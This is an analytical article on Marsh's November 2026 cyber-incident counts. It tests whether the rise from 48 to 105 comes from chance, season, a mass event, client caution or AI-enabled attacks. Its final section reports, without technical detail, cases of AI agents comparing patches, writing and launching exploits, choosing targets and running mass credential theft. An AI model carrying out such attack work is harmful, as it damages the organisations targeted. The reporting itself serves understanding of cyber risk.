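# Marsh's November 2026 data on AI and the rise in cyber incidents

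## What did Marsh report, and what does it count?

Marsh is an insurance broker, which helps organisations buy insurance and make claims. When hackers break into a client's network, or a client's systems fail, Marsh tends to hear about it early because the client wants its insurer to pay. In November 2026, Marsh said that its clients had reported 48 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of May 2026 and 105 in the last two weeks of October. A Marsh executive attributed a significant number of the incidents to attackers' use of artificial intelligence (AI). Marsh's earlier counts included data breaches, extortion, fraud and system failures, and some of the reports were only precautionary. It is unclear whether "incident" covers as much in the new figures.

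### The Reuters article of 17 November

Noor Zainab Hussain and Manya Saini reported the figures for Reuters in a short article, which Claims Journal ran as *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). Marsh supplied the counts, and Meredith Schnur, who leads the US and Canada cyber practice at Marsh Risk, the group's broking business, interpreted them. Schnur said there were signs that attackers were using AI-enabled and agentic tools to find vulnerabilities. (Agentic tools use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.) "I would say we could attribute AI to a significant number of these," Schnur added.

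Schnur gave two main reasons for the rise: the speed and scale of AI tool adoption, and the longer time organisations were taking to contain and respond to attacks.

The first doesn't specify whose adoption Schnur meant. Schnur more likely meant attackers, since the article goes on to describe AI helping them exploit unpatched software, exposed systems and weak identity controls much faster. But a company that rolls out AI tools in a hurry can also open new ways into its own network. *Cyber claims grow more complex and costly*, a trade article on Marsh's global claims report for 2025, lists new kinds of error in AI deployments and vendors' services among the ways Marsh expects AI to raise risk. If part of the increase came from companies' own use of AI, AI would still be a cause, but attackers' skill with it would explain less of the increase.

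Slow containment makes each incident longer and more expensive, but it adds to a count of new reports only indirectly. An intruder with more time may reach a supplier or customer, who then also reports an incident, or a minor intrusion may grow into something worth reporting. The slower response could also be partly a result of the rise in incidents. Incident response firms were so busy in October that some turned victims away, according to a Reuters survey in The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026).

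Schnur also said that AI "is not a peril" and called it an amplification of risk in all areas. In insurance, a peril is a cause of loss that a policy can name and an insurer can price, such as fire or theft. On Schnur's view, AI makes existing perils, such as phishing and extortion, more frequent or more effective, but is not one itself. Willis, a rival broker, had reached much the same position in June after analysing 5,500 claims dating from January 2013 to January 2026. Willis' *Cyber insurance is delivering meaningful financial protection* (2026) describes AI as not yet a stand-alone driver of claims, but as materially amplifying social engineering (tricking people into giving access or money), deepfake phishing and ransomware. If AI is not a category of its own, a tally of incidents by type cannot show its share of Marsh's figures, and someone has to judge case by case.

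Reuters writes in its headline that AI advances "coincide" with the rise, but its opening sentence presents the Marsh data as showing that AI is leading to more incidents. Schnur also makes a causal claim, though a hedged one ("we could attribute"). Two counts taken five months apart can support only the headline's wording. Any support for the causal claim must come from what Marsh's staff and the investigators saw in individual cases, which Reuters does not describe. The article also gives no number for "significant", which could mean 25 of the 105 incidents or 80.

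### A broker, and what it gains

A broker advises clients on what insurance to buy, places their policies with one or more insurers, and helps them claim. The insurers take the premiums and pay for losses. Marsh's *Annual Report 2025* calls Marsh Risk the world's leading insurance broker and risk adviser, with about 52,000 employees and clients in 130 countries; it brought in 54% of the group's $27 billion revenue that year. Unlike a single insurer, a broker of this size sees incidents among many insurers' customers, but it sees nothing of companies that buy insurance through someone else or don't buy any.

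On 14 January 2026, the Marsh McLennan group was renamed Marsh, and its broking business, previously called Marsh, became Marsh Risk. The older Marsh studies of cyber claims therefore come from the business where Schnur works. Guy Carpenter, the group's reinsurance broker (reinsurance is the insurance that insurers buy), became Marsh Re on 1 September (Marsh, 2026).

Marsh has a commercial interest in the subject. A significant part of its broking revenue comes from commissions on clients' premiums, so its income rises when more companies buy cyber cover or when cover costs more. In its annual report, Marsh warned investors that softer prices in property and casualty insurance might continue to reduce its profits. The firm also sells advice on cyber risk, response planning and simulated crises. News that incidents have doubled because of AI helps it sell both insurance and advice.

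But Marsh also has a small stake in fewer claims. About 7% of Marsh Risk's 2025 revenue came from insurers in forms other than ordinary commissions and fees, and part of that depends on how profitable the business it places turns out to be. Stronger evidence is that Marsh has published figures that didn't help its sales. In February 2026, *Cyber claims frequency falls 29% in US, Canada in 2025* (Lerner) reported a study in which Marsh attributed the fall partly to clients' better security. So there is little reason to doubt that clients reported 105 incidents. Marsh's commercial interest matters more for its choice of which two fortnights of the year to give to a news agency.

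### From a break-in to a number

A cyber policy typically covers damages that a company owes after a data breach, the cost of recovery, and profits lost while systems are down, according to The Straits Times' *AI-fuelled cyberattacks drive claims surge at Japan insurers* (2026). The policyholder bears the first part of any loss, called the retention, and the insurer pays above that up to a limit. The *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, counted nearly 4.4 million US policies in 2024. About 55% were endorsements, which add cyber cover to another policy. Another 42% were primary policies, which pay first, and the remaining 3% were excess policies, which pay only once a loss has used up the layer below. A large company may have one primary insurer and several excess insurers above it.

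This example shows how an attack can enter a broker's figures or be left out of them. Suppose a manufacturer of machine parts in Ohio has used Marsh to buy a primary policy with a $10 million limit and a $500,000 retention, and an excess policy on top. On 28 September 2026, attackers get in through an unpatched server and spend three weeks copying files. On Tuesday 20 October, the morning shift finds the production systems encrypted and a ransom note on the screens.

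If the manufacturer had not bought cyber insurance, it would have had no insurer to notify, and Marsh would probably never have heard of the attack. Many small firms have no such insurance. In Japan, for example, only 8.8% of small and medium-sized business owners said in 2025 that they had it, according to The Straits Times.

An incident's date is the day the company discovers it. The manufacturer's incident falls in the October window because its files were encrypted on the 20th, although the break-in happened in September. If the thieves had only copied data, the company might not have found out until December, or until the files turned up for sale, and the incident would have fallen outside the window. Attacks that only steal data are becoming the norm. In Marsh's *UK Cyber Claims 2025*, the share of extortion claims in which attackers deployed ransomware falls from 70% in 2021 to 24%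 in 2025, and one explanation given is that data theft is quicker and harder to detect. A fortnight's reports therefore include both new attacks and older ones that companies have only just discovered.

Next the manufacturer calls its broker. Marsh describes the first day's steps for its British clients, and they would be much the same in Ohio. The client establishes what happened, when it happened and was noticed, which systems are down and what data may be gone. Marsh's incident management team gives initial guidance, the broker retrieves the policy, and Marsh assigns a claims advocate to argue the client's side with the insurer. Marsh advises clients not to circulate the policy by company email, presumably because an intruder who read it would learn how much the insurer would pay. Marsh knows about the incident by this point, possibly before the insurer does.

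The client then contacts the insurer's 24-hour hotline or monitored mailbox, mainly to warn that the client will need help. The client has to do this early because many policies require the insurer's consent before the client hires anyone, and many insurers require the client to choose from a panel of approved firms.

After the call, Marsh normally sends an official notification to the primary insurer and any excess insurer. A notification formally reports an incident or claim, in most cases before anyone knows what the loss will be. If the manufacturer had caught the intruders on the second day and expected to spend $200,000 on cleaning up, the finance director might well have seen no point in telling the insurer, which would pay nothing below the $500,000 retention. Many breaches are about this size. Marsh's *Ransomware*, a study of the claims that its US and Canadian clients reported in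 2023, puts the median cost of lawyers, forensics and notices to affected people at around $160,000. The average was about $1 million because a few large events pulled it up. Marsh's *Europe Cyber Claims Report 2025* notes that financial institutions tend to have higher retentions, which can affect whether they notify.

Companies may also send notifications as a precaution. Policies usually require prompt notice, and a company that waits too long risks losing its cover, so a firm that only suspects a problem, perhaps because a supplier has had a breach, may report it even if no loss follows. These precautionary notices can affect the totals. Notifications from Marsh's German clients rose by 22% in 2025 while those for Europe as a whole fell. Marsh attributed the German rise to both attackers' stronger focus on the country and a larger volume of precautionary notices, but did not say how much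 each contributed. Some extra caution among American clients would not be surprising after October 2026's alarming headlines, though nothing in the Reuters article shows that it occurred.

With the insurer's consent, the manufacturer now hires privacy lawyers. The lawyers, rather than the manufacturer, hire the forensic firm because work that a law firm commissions is more likely to stay confidential under legal privilege if the company is later sued. This makes AI's role harder to establish, since the best evidence of how the intruders got in, and with what tools, is in documents that the victim has good reason not to share. If the forensic firm finds that nobody broke in, the notification has still gone out.

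The incident only then becomes a claim in the strict sense, which is a request for payment. The average ransomware event in the Willis data lasts 25 days and costs $5.3 million, much of it in lost business. At that pace, the manufacturer would be running normally again on 14 November, three days before Reuters published the October count. Its claims advocate would be going through invoices with the insurer's adjuster and checking whether another policy might also cover the loss. Marsh found that clients who used panel firms waited just over two months from notification to confirmation of cover or a first payment, while other clients waited more than twelve months. The Ohio manufacturer might receive money around the turn of the year.

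Many cyber claims close without any payment. US insurers closed 28,555 claims without payment in 2024 and 9,941 with one, according to NAIC. Excess policies distort this ratio because excess insurers are notified of incidents that never grow large enough to trigger their coverage. They closed 21 claims without payment for every one they paid. Primary policies are a better guide, and insurers paid on 35% of the primary claims they closed. At that rate, insurers would pay in fewer than 40 of the 105 cases in Marsh's October figure, but Marsh's clients may well differ from the national average, so this is only a rough indication. The Willis figures show a similar gap between notifications and costs, with attacks that reached the victim through a vendor making up 42% of ransomware notifications but 5% of the costs.

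### What Marsh has put into its counts before

Reuters used the word "incidents" without defining it. Marsh's own publications use several terms. The British report has "claims" in its title but counts "notifications", and the US and Canadian study uses both "claims" and "events". For most purposes, these terms all mean a client's report that something has happened. Which kinds of events qualify matters more than which term is used.

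Marsh's count for 2023 covered much more than hacking, because it included claims under cyber, media, and technology and telecom errors and omissions policies. Errors and omissions insurance covers a company when customers say its product or service failed them, for example when a software firm's faulty update stops a client's warehouse. Media insurance covers complaints such as defamation or copyright infringement. Ransomware and other extortion made up less than 20% of the total in both 2022 and 2023. Privacy claims and break-ins without an extortion demand made up a much larger share.

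Some of these events involve no attacker. Marsh's European figures for 2024 included notifications from the CrowdStrike outage, when the security company's faulty software update disabled computers around the world. Marsh says a main reason the total was lower in 2025 is that no similar event occurred. Its privacy category also includes disputes over website tracking and consent. In Britain, Marsh recorded a sharp rise in privacy claims that involved no breach in 2025, and linked it partly to American privacy laws and to lawsuits over tracking technologies and cookies.

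Attackers' AI tools cannot have caused a lawsuit over cookies or a botched update. If the 105 incidents follow the old definition, they include some that AI tools can't explain, and the "significant number" that Schnur attributes to AI must come from the rest. If Marsh used a narrower definition in November, counting only attacks, that problem disappears, but readers would have to adjust the figures before comparing them with the old ones.

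Marsh's "clients" may include companies that came to it through other brokers. Holly Waszak, Marsh's head of cyber claims in Britain, told the law firm Stewarts that the team's notifications came from its "retail and wholesale books" (*2025 sees sharp rise in cyber insurance claims*). Retail business comes from Marsh's own customers, while wholesale business usually reaches a broker through other brokers. The British figures therefore probably include companies that would not think of themselves as Marsh clients. It is unknown whether the November count does too.

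### What the November figures leave out

Anyone who wants to interpret the two numbers soon runs into missing information.

- Reuters does not name the region. Schnur's post covers the United States and Canada, and the size of the figures fits that area: the 1,800 or so claims of 2023 work out at roughly 70 every two weeks, which lies between 48 and 105. A worldwide count should be higher. This is an inference, and Marsh could settle it with one word.
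- The number of clients is missing, in May and in October. Marsh named growth in the number of clients buying cyber insurance as one reason for its record total in 2023. Such growth could hardly double a count in five months, but it could account for a slice of the increase. The mix of clients matters too. Chubb's *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* (2026), from a large insurer, describes claims frequency at a five-year low among mid-size and large businesses in Europe and a sharp increase among small ones.
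- There is no breakdown by type. Sixty extra ransomware attacks and sixty extra notices about a single vendor's breach would look identical.
- Severity is absent as well, and at two and a half weeks' distance it could hardly have been otherwise for the October incidents. The largest single loss in the Willis study exceeds $500 million, so one bad case in May could outweigh everything in October.
- Nothing fills the gap between the two windows. With the counts for June to mid-October a reader could tell a steady climb from a sudden jump, and those would suggest different causes.
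- The same two weeks of 2025 are missing, and with them the simplest check on whether late October is always busier than late May.

There is also no explanation of why Marsh chose these particular weeks. The choice is no cause for suspicion if Marsh routinely compares fortnights, but the doubling overstates the change if someone searched the year for a quiet period to compare with a busy one.

Marsh does not appear to have published a fuller version of the figures. The closest is its *Global Cyber Claims Trends Report*, released on 23 June 2026, according to Insurance Times (2026). That report covers 2025, so its data stop five months before the first of the two windows. Its material on AI is largely a forecast that the technology will lower barriers to entry for attackers and let them work on a larger scale and more convincingly. Marsh's South African business disclosed even less, and would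 describe its number of cyber claims only as substantial in ITWeb's *Short-term risk from AI and cyber security has spiked, warns Marsh Africa*.

Marsh probably has most of the missing details. Its British report charts notifications for every quarter since 2017 and breaks down the 2025 notifications by industry and cause. The US and Canadian study gives the share of cyber policyholders that reported an event in each of five years, which ranged from 16% to 21%. A company that keeps such records could produce weekly counts for 2025 and 2026, by type of incident, without collecting new data.

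## Is a jump from 48 to 105 more than chance, season or one large event?

The number of incidents Marsh's clients report would vary from one fortnight to the next even if cyber crime didn't change. Before asking what AI contributed, it makes sense to check how much of the rise other factors could explain. The October count may have been high by chance, or late October may always be busier than late May. One event may have hit many clients at once. Clients may also have become quicker to report, or Marsh may have had more of them. Two counts aren't enough to tell which of these happened, but together with Marsh's reports on earlier years they roughly limit how much each could explain.

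### Could it be luck?

Statisticians usually start with the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a period if they happen independently and at a steady average rate. Its variance equals its mean, so the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the mean. If a broker averages 100 incidents a fortnight, the standard deviation would be 10, and about two fortnights in three would have between 90 and 110 incidents.

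If the true rate was the same in May and October, each of the 153 incidents was equally likely to fall in either window, and the October count should behave like the number of heads in 153 coin tosses. The expected count is then 76.5, with a standard deviation of 6.2 (half the square root of 153). Marsh's October count of 105 is 4.6 standard deviations above that. The chance of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, is roughly five in a million.

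The same model gives a range for the size of the rise. The ratio of the counts is 105/48, or 2.19, and its natural logarithm is 0.783. The standard error of that logarithm is √(1/48 + 1/105), or 0.174. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.783 and converting back from logarithms gives a 95% interval for the ratio of 1.55 to 3.08. On these assumptions, the underlying rate very probably rose by at least half.

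One assumption behind the figure of five in a million is that nobody looked at the counts before choosing which weeks to compare. The period from 18 May to 31 October is one day short of twelve fortnights, which form 66 possible pairs. If Marsh picked the most striking pair, the chance of finding one as uneven as 48 and 105 by luck alone is at most 66 times five in a million, or about 1 in 3,000. Searching all 21 full fortnights from January to October would raise that to about 1 in 1,000, which still makes luck a poor explanation.

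If Marsh chose to compare the quietest and busiest fortnights, that casts more doubt on the size of the rise than on whether there was one. Across twelve fortnights with a constant average of 76.5 incidents, the quietest and busiest would typically differ by about 29, for example 62 and 91. Comparing those two would show a rise of almost 50% even though the underlying rate had not changed. The actual gap was 57, about twice as large, but if Marsh did choose the extremes, the ratio of 2.19 overstates how much the rate changed.

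### Incidents that come in groups

The other assumption, independence, is harder to defend. A breach at one payroll company can lead dozens of its customers to contact their insurers in the same week. This clustering makes counts vary more than a Poisson model predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion. They measure it by dividing the variance by the mean. The ratio is 1 for a Poisson count and would be 5 if incidents always arrived in groups of five.

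If the variance is five times the mean, the standard error grows by the square root of five. The interval for the ratio then widens to between 1.02 and 4.69, and the chance of so large a difference under equal rates rises from five in a million to between 4% and 5%, which is borderline by the usual 5% standard. If Marsh also picked the lowest and highest fortnights, the rise is no longer significant, because the gap between the extremes of twelve such fortnights would typically be about 64, more than the 57 that Marsh reported. In that case, even a variance of twice the mean would be enough to make the rise insignificant at the 5% level.

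A variance five times the mean is plausible. It would arise over the long run if a typical fortnight brought 73 unrelated incidents and, about once every 15 months, a single event produced 100 notifications at once. Marsh has seen larger events than that. But nearly every fortnight would still vary like a Poisson count, and the rare exception would stand far above the rest for an obvious reason. Large events can therefore explain the jump from 48 to 105 only if one happened in the second half of October.

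Clusters can also build up slowly. At-Bay (2026), a US cyber insurer, found that a single ransomware group, Akira, drove a 53% increase in ransomware frequency in the second half of 2025, and that 86% of Akira's attacks hit networks with a device from the firewall supplier SonicWall. A campaign like that would raise Marsh's count for months without a single large event, but not by much. Extortion made up less than 20% of Marsh's US and Canadian claims in 2023. If that share is still similar, 53% more ransomware would raise the total by about a tenth, from 48 incidents to 53.

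### What is a normal fortnight for Marsh?

Marsh's annual totals help to show whether May was unusually quiet, October unusually busy, or both. Clients in the United States and Canada reported more than 1,800 claims in 2023. Snape's *AI is not the enemy* reports that Schnur put the 2024 total at over 2,000. The 29% fall that Lerner reported for 2025 comes from a Marsh study, which the law firm McCarthy Tétrault cites in *Cyber Insurance Trends* (2026) as *Cyber Claims 2025*, dated 27 January 2026. If the percentage applies to the same count as Schnur's 2,000, the 2025 total was about 1,420.

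| Year | Claims, US and Canada | Average per fortnight | May 2026 (48) against that average | October 2026 (105) against that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,800+ | 69 | 30% lower | 52% higher |
| 2024 | 2,000+ | 77 | 37% lower | 37% higher |
| 2025 | about 1,420 (inferred) | about 55 | 12% lower | 93% higher |

October was busy by the standard of any of these years, but how unusual May looks depends on the baseline year. Compared with 2023, May was quiet, which explains 21 of the 57 additional incidents, and October's high count explains the other 36. Compared with 2025, May was close to normal and October accounts for 50 of the 57. The most recent year is usually the best guide to the present, which favours the 2025 baseline. If October's pace lasted for twelve months, Marsh would record 1,260 incidents, above the 2024 figure.

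According to Lerner, claims frequency began to rise from quarter to quarter in late 2025, which Marsh said made 2026 difficult to forecast. If that rise had continued through the winter and spring, the fortnight in May should have been above the 2025 average, but it was below. Either the rise faded, as it would if claims are always heavier late in the year, or late May was an unusually quiet fortnight in a busier period. In both cases, starting the comparison in May makes the increase look larger. A steady upward trend is also hard to fit to the numbers, because going from 48 to 105 in five months would take growth of about 60% a quarter.

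The annual totals vary far more than a Poisson count would. If the rate had been constant, a fall from 2,000 to 1,420 would be about ten standard deviations. Other firms' records vary in much the same way, so Marsh's record-keeping is unlikely to be the cause. Aon's *North America cyber risk maturity grows amid systemic cyber events* reports 1,228 incidents among that broker's US clients in 2024, 22% more than the year before. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) gives claims per 100 policies, which removes the effect of gaining or losing customers. For US companies with revenue of $1 billion or more, the rate fell from 22.3 in 2021 to 8.9 in 2022, then went from 9.4 in 2023 to 15.2 in 2024 and back to just under 10 in 2025. The real rate of claims can therefore change by a factor of two or more from one year to the next, so a doubling at Marsh would not be implausible. A baseline from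 even one year earlier may also be badly out of date.

Readers also can't safely treat Marsh's totals from different publications as one series. Marsh's *UK cyber insurance claims in 2024 trend one-third higher* (2025) put British claims in 2024 at 20% below those of 2023. A year later, Marsh reported 668 British notifications for 2025, 8% more than in 2024, and called this the highest number to date. That makes about 620 for 2024, which agrees with the figure of around 600 that Marsh's Holly Waszak gave Stewarts. But if 620 was 20% below 2023, then 2023 had about 770 and 2025 was not a record. Marsh probably revised the 2023 figure or changed what it counts. The global figures have a similar mismatch. *Cyber claims grow more complex and costly* reports that Marsh described the volume of attacks in 2025 as comparable to 2024, while Marsh's European report describes a global pattern of lower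 notification counts, though the first statement may be about attacks and the second about notifications.

The baseline also depends on how Marsh defines an incident, since its earlier totals include claims that involve no attacker. According to Snape, many of those from 2024 were privacy claims without a breach. If the November figures count only attacks, the baseline should be lower than 69 or 55, and October stands out more. If they use a broader definition than before, the baseline should be higher and October stands out less, though it is hard to think what Marsh could have added.

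These totals also give a better indication of which clients the November figures cover. In 2025 there were about 55 incidents a fortnight in the United States and Canada and about 26 in Britain, or roughly 80 across the three countries. A worldwide count of 48 would be far below that, but 48 is an ordinary number for the United States and Canada alone. The November figures therefore most likely cover only Schnur's region, though they could be worldwide if Marsh used a much narrower definition of an incident.

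### The time of year

For season alone to explain the rise, a normal late October would have to be more than twice as busy as a normal late May. In Marsh's British reports, the third and fourth quarters were the busiest in both 2024 and 2025. But Marsh links the third-quarter peaks of 2023 and 2024 to single incidents, and the timing of a single incident, such as a software failure in July, is not evidence of a seasonal pattern. The third quarter of 2025 is better evidence, because activity rose again and Marsh found many separate events behind the rise.

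If the British seasonal pattern were strong enough to turn 48 into 105, about 69% of 2025's notifications (458 of 668) would have come in the second half of the year. Marsh's description of heightened activity in that half doesn't suggest so uneven a split.

Claims figures from the insurer Allianz Commercial allow an estimate of the seasonal effect. IT-Online's *Cyber insurance claims stabilise, but challenges becoming more sophisticated* (2025) reports that Allianz had around 300 cyber claims in the first half of 2025 and expected around 700 for the year. That leaves about 400 for the second half, a third more than in the first. The same increase applied to Marsh's May count of 48 gives 64 incidents for October. The actual October count of 105 is 1.64 times that, with a Poisson interval from 1.17 to 2.31. A seasonal effect of this size would explain 16 of the 57 additional incidents.

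Even that probably overstates the seasonal effect. Allianz Commercial expected the increase in losses from Black Friday onwards, when shops are busy and have most to lose from an outage (*Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain*, 2025). In 2026, Black Friday fell on 27 November, almost four weeks after Marsh's second window closed. Allianz's second-half figure was also a forecast, and its portfolio differs from Marsh's.

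Public holidays could also account for some of the increase. The last two weeks of May 2026 included Victoria Day in Canada on the 18th and Memorial Day in the United States on the 25th, so each country had nine working days. The last two weeks of October had ten, because Columbus Day and Canadian Thanksgiving had already fallen on the 12th. If companies reported incidents only on working days, the rate rose from 5.3 to 10.5 per working day, a ratio of 1.97 compared with 2.19 for the raw counts.

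But holidays also attract attackers. Insurance Journal's *Behind the Surge* (2025) describes "cyber Friday", the growing tendency of attackers to strike on the Friday before a long weekend, when fewer IT staff are at work. An attack on Friday 22 May that staff discovered the following Tuesday would still count in the May window. Long weekends may therefore have both raised and lowered the May figure, and the net effect is unlikely to be large.

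### One large event

A single event could easily account for the increase of 57 incidents. Claims Journal (2024) reports that more than 75 Marsh clients notified their insurers on 19 July 2024, the first day of the CrowdStrike outage, and that more than 200 had done so by early August. An event that led to a little over a quarter as many notifications would have been enough to raise Marsh's count from 48 to 105.

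One large event can account for a small share of a year's claims and still more than double the count for a fortnight. Chubb's *Navigating the Cyber Claims Landscape* (2025) attributes between 1.4% and 6.1% of the claims reported in each year from 2020 to 2024 to widespread events (single events that affect many companies at the same time). A year has 26 fortnights, so if one such event produced 5% of a year's claims within a single fortnight, it would add 1.3 times a normal fortnight's total.

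Mass events have been large enough to move even Marsh's annual totals. Marsh named the MOVEit attack, in which criminals used a flaw in file-transfer software to steal data from many organisations, among the causes of its record total in 2023. The following year had both CrowdStrike and the ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments. Marathe (2026) reported in *Marsh*, a short article for The Insurer, that Marsh put the 29% fall in 2025 down partly to the lack of comparable events. Without the 200 CrowdStrike notices, the 2024 total would have been 1,800 and the fall to 1,420 would still have been 21%, so CrowdStrike accounts for only part of the drop. Insurance Times noted that the absence of another CrowdStrike also helped to bring notifications in Europe down in 2025, for the first time in three years.

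At least one event in the second half of October 2026 might explain the jump. The Business Times reported that on 21 October, governments in Europe took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the web. Because PHP is so widely used, the vulnerabilities could have prompted many companies to notify their insurers in the same week. No published account connects them to Marsh's figures.

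Schnur's remarks give some reason to doubt that one event caused the rise. Neither of the main factors Schnur named in Claims Journal was a single event, and attackers can find the weaknesses the article lists, such as unpatched software, in one company at a time as well as in thousands at once. Schnur also gave reporters the CrowdStrike count on the day of that outage, so probably had the possibility of a mass event in mind, and would probably have mentioned it if Schnur knew that half of October's incidents came from one supplier. This evidence is circumstantial, and Marsh could provide direct evidence by publishing the largest number of October incidents that share a cause.

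Even if one such event caused the rise, AI could still have contributed to it. For example, attackers might have used AI to exploit one flaw against sixty companies. But the rise would then be a poor guide to the rate to expect in November or December, since the count would fall back once companies had fixed the flaw.

### More cautious clients, or more clients

Notifications can also rise because companies report more readily. The clearest case in Marsh's records is Germany's 22% rise in 2025, which came partly from precautionary notices. If caution explained all of that rise, and American clients changed their habits as much between May and October as German clients did in a year, adjusting for the change would raise the May count from 48 to 59. The October count of 105 would still be 1.8 times as high.

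A gradual change of habit is therefore too weak to explain the rise, but a sudden scare could prompt many clients to notify insurers at once. The notices on the first day of the CrowdStrike outage came before any client had filed a claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Outage Spurs Insurance Clients to Ready Cyber Claims* (2024). Marsh had encouraged this by advising clients that they could notify insurers before they knew the extent of the loss or could put a number on it. After a well-publicised event, then, Marsh's count partly measures how many clients think they might have been affected. Caution could explain a large part of the October rise only if an event or a run of frightening news gave many clients the same reason to worry.

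Growth in the number of clients is the weakest explanation. For it to account for the whole rise, Marsh would have needed 2.19 times as many insured clients in October as in May, and a firm that had more than doubled its cyber business in five months would have told its investors. The US market as a whole has not been growing nearly that fast. NAIC's *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* (2025) shows that the number of US policies fell by 0.03% in 2024, while claims rose by almost 40%.

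Growth in the number of clients contributed to Marsh's record in 2023, but the share of clients that reported at least one event also rose that year, from 18% to 21%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Insurance Claims Hit Record High in North America*. If Marsh's client base grew 5% between May and October 2026, which would be fast, that would add two or three incidents.

### What the arithmetic leaves

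Chance alone can't explain the jump from 48 to 105 unless incidents arrive in large groups. Client growth, gradual changes in reporting habits and the usual difference between spring and autumn are each much too small to double the count.

Several of these explanations together are harder to dismiss. A seasonal rise of a third (the Allianz estimate), a 22% rise from caution (the whole German increase) and 5% more clients would together raise 48 to 82. The October count of 105 is still 28% higher than that, but the Poisson interval for the remaining ratio runs from 0.91 to 1.80, so chance could explain the rest. Each of these figures is near the top of what the evidence allows, and it would take some coincidence for all of them to apply at once, but nobody can rule that out from two counts.

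A mass event in late October is also possible. It would not require a coincidence, but it would have to be about a quarter the size of CrowdStrike, and Schnur would have to have chosen not to mention it. A real increase in attacks on Marsh's clients, or at least in attacks they noticed, seems the most likely main cause, because October was well above the average for each of the previous three years and Schnur described no single source. The size of the increase is much less certain. October was between 1.4 and 1.9 times as busy as normal when compared with those averages instead of with one fortnight in May, and some of that difference may still be due to season or caution.

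## How could AI make attacks faster and more numerous?

If attacks on Marsh's clients did increase between May and October 2026, something must have made attacks faster, cheaper or more successful in that time. Marsh pointed to three weaknesses that AI helps attackers exploit: unpatched software, exposed systems and weak identity controls. Criminals were exploiting all three long before they had AI models, but AI reduces the skilled human work that each attack takes.

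### What attackers have to do, and where AI helps

When a software company releases a patch to fix a flaw, the patch also gives attackers a clue to where the flaw was. To use the flaw, they must work out what the patch changed, write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), check that it works, and find organisations that have not installed the patch. Understanding the patch and writing the exploit used to take a specialist. In November 2026, Google's threat analysts reported the first case they had seen of AI doing this work alone. AI agents on one attacker's server compared popular web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

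Many AI-written exploits don't work, though. After PHP's developers patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of useless exploits appeared online. The Google analysts also found that attackers' AI tools leave traces in network traffic and code, which makes them easier to catch. Even a working exploit fails if the system's owner has already installed the patch.

Attackers have long used automatic scanners to find exposed systems, which are ones that outsiders can reach over the internet but shouldn't be able to, such as a company database. The slow part was going through the results and deciding what to attack. Unit 42, the research and incident response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking attacker whose AI agent chose targets and started attacks by itself. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* quotes Unit 42 as saying that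 the agent did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes". But the attacks that Unit 42 confirmed as successful were ones the attacker carried out by hand.

Companies may also be giving attackers more exposed systems to find by installing AI software in a hurry. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's analysts counted more than 1,500 flaws disclosed in AI-related software in the first eight months of 2026. Attackers have used few of them so far. In the first half of the year, the security company VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of those known to have been exploited, and its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that only 28 were in AI products.

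Weak identity controls let an attacker log in as somebody else. The attacker needs a working password or access token, and must then get from that account to something valuable. In Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report*, which covers more than 750 major incidents, identity weaknesses played a material role in nearly 90% of investigations.

AI helps attackers collect and sort stolen logins. In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated an attacker who had used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours. The attacker stole thousands, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

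A stolen password may still fail if the company requires a second login check, or the account may not have access to anything important. Criminals often get around the second check by phoning staff. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that voice phishing accounted for 11% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, and email phishing for 6%. Live conversation is probably harder to automate than email, so AI may have sped up this step less.

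### A race between patching and exploitation

A simple model shows how faster exploit development alone can produce more victims. Suppose organisations take 30 days on average to install a patch, and each unpatched system has the same chance of being patched on any given day. Patching times then follow an exponential distribution, and the share of systems still unpatched *t* days after the patch's release is e^(−*t*/30). If a working exploit arrives on day 30, 37% of systems are still exposed to it. If it arrives on day 5, 85% are. The earlier exploit therefore threatens 2.3 times as many systems, even though the type of attack, the number of attackers and the speed of patching are the same.

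This is an illustration, and it is a coincidence that 2.3 is close to Marsh's ratio of 2.19. The result depends heavily on the patching time, and measured patching times are longer than 30 days. Synack, a security testing company, reported a mean of 38 days among its customers in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* gives a median of 43 days from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. The credit rating agency Moody's found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to exploit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. The same model gives smaller increases for all of these:

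| Time to patch | Still open on day 30 | Still open on day 5 | Increase in exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 30 days (illustration) | 37% | 85% | 2.3-fold |
| Mean of 38 days (Synack) | 45% | 88% | 1.9-fold |
| Median of 43 days (Verizon) | 62% | 92% | 1.5-fold |
| Median of 87 days (Moody's) | 79% | 96% | 1.2-fold |

Faster exploits make the most difference to organisations that patch fairly quickly, because slow patchers were likely to be open to attack either way. It is unclear whether patching is getting slower. Synack's mean patching time fell from 63 days to 38 in a year, while Verizon's median rose from 32 to 43. Synack's customers pay for regular testing, so they are probably more careful than most.

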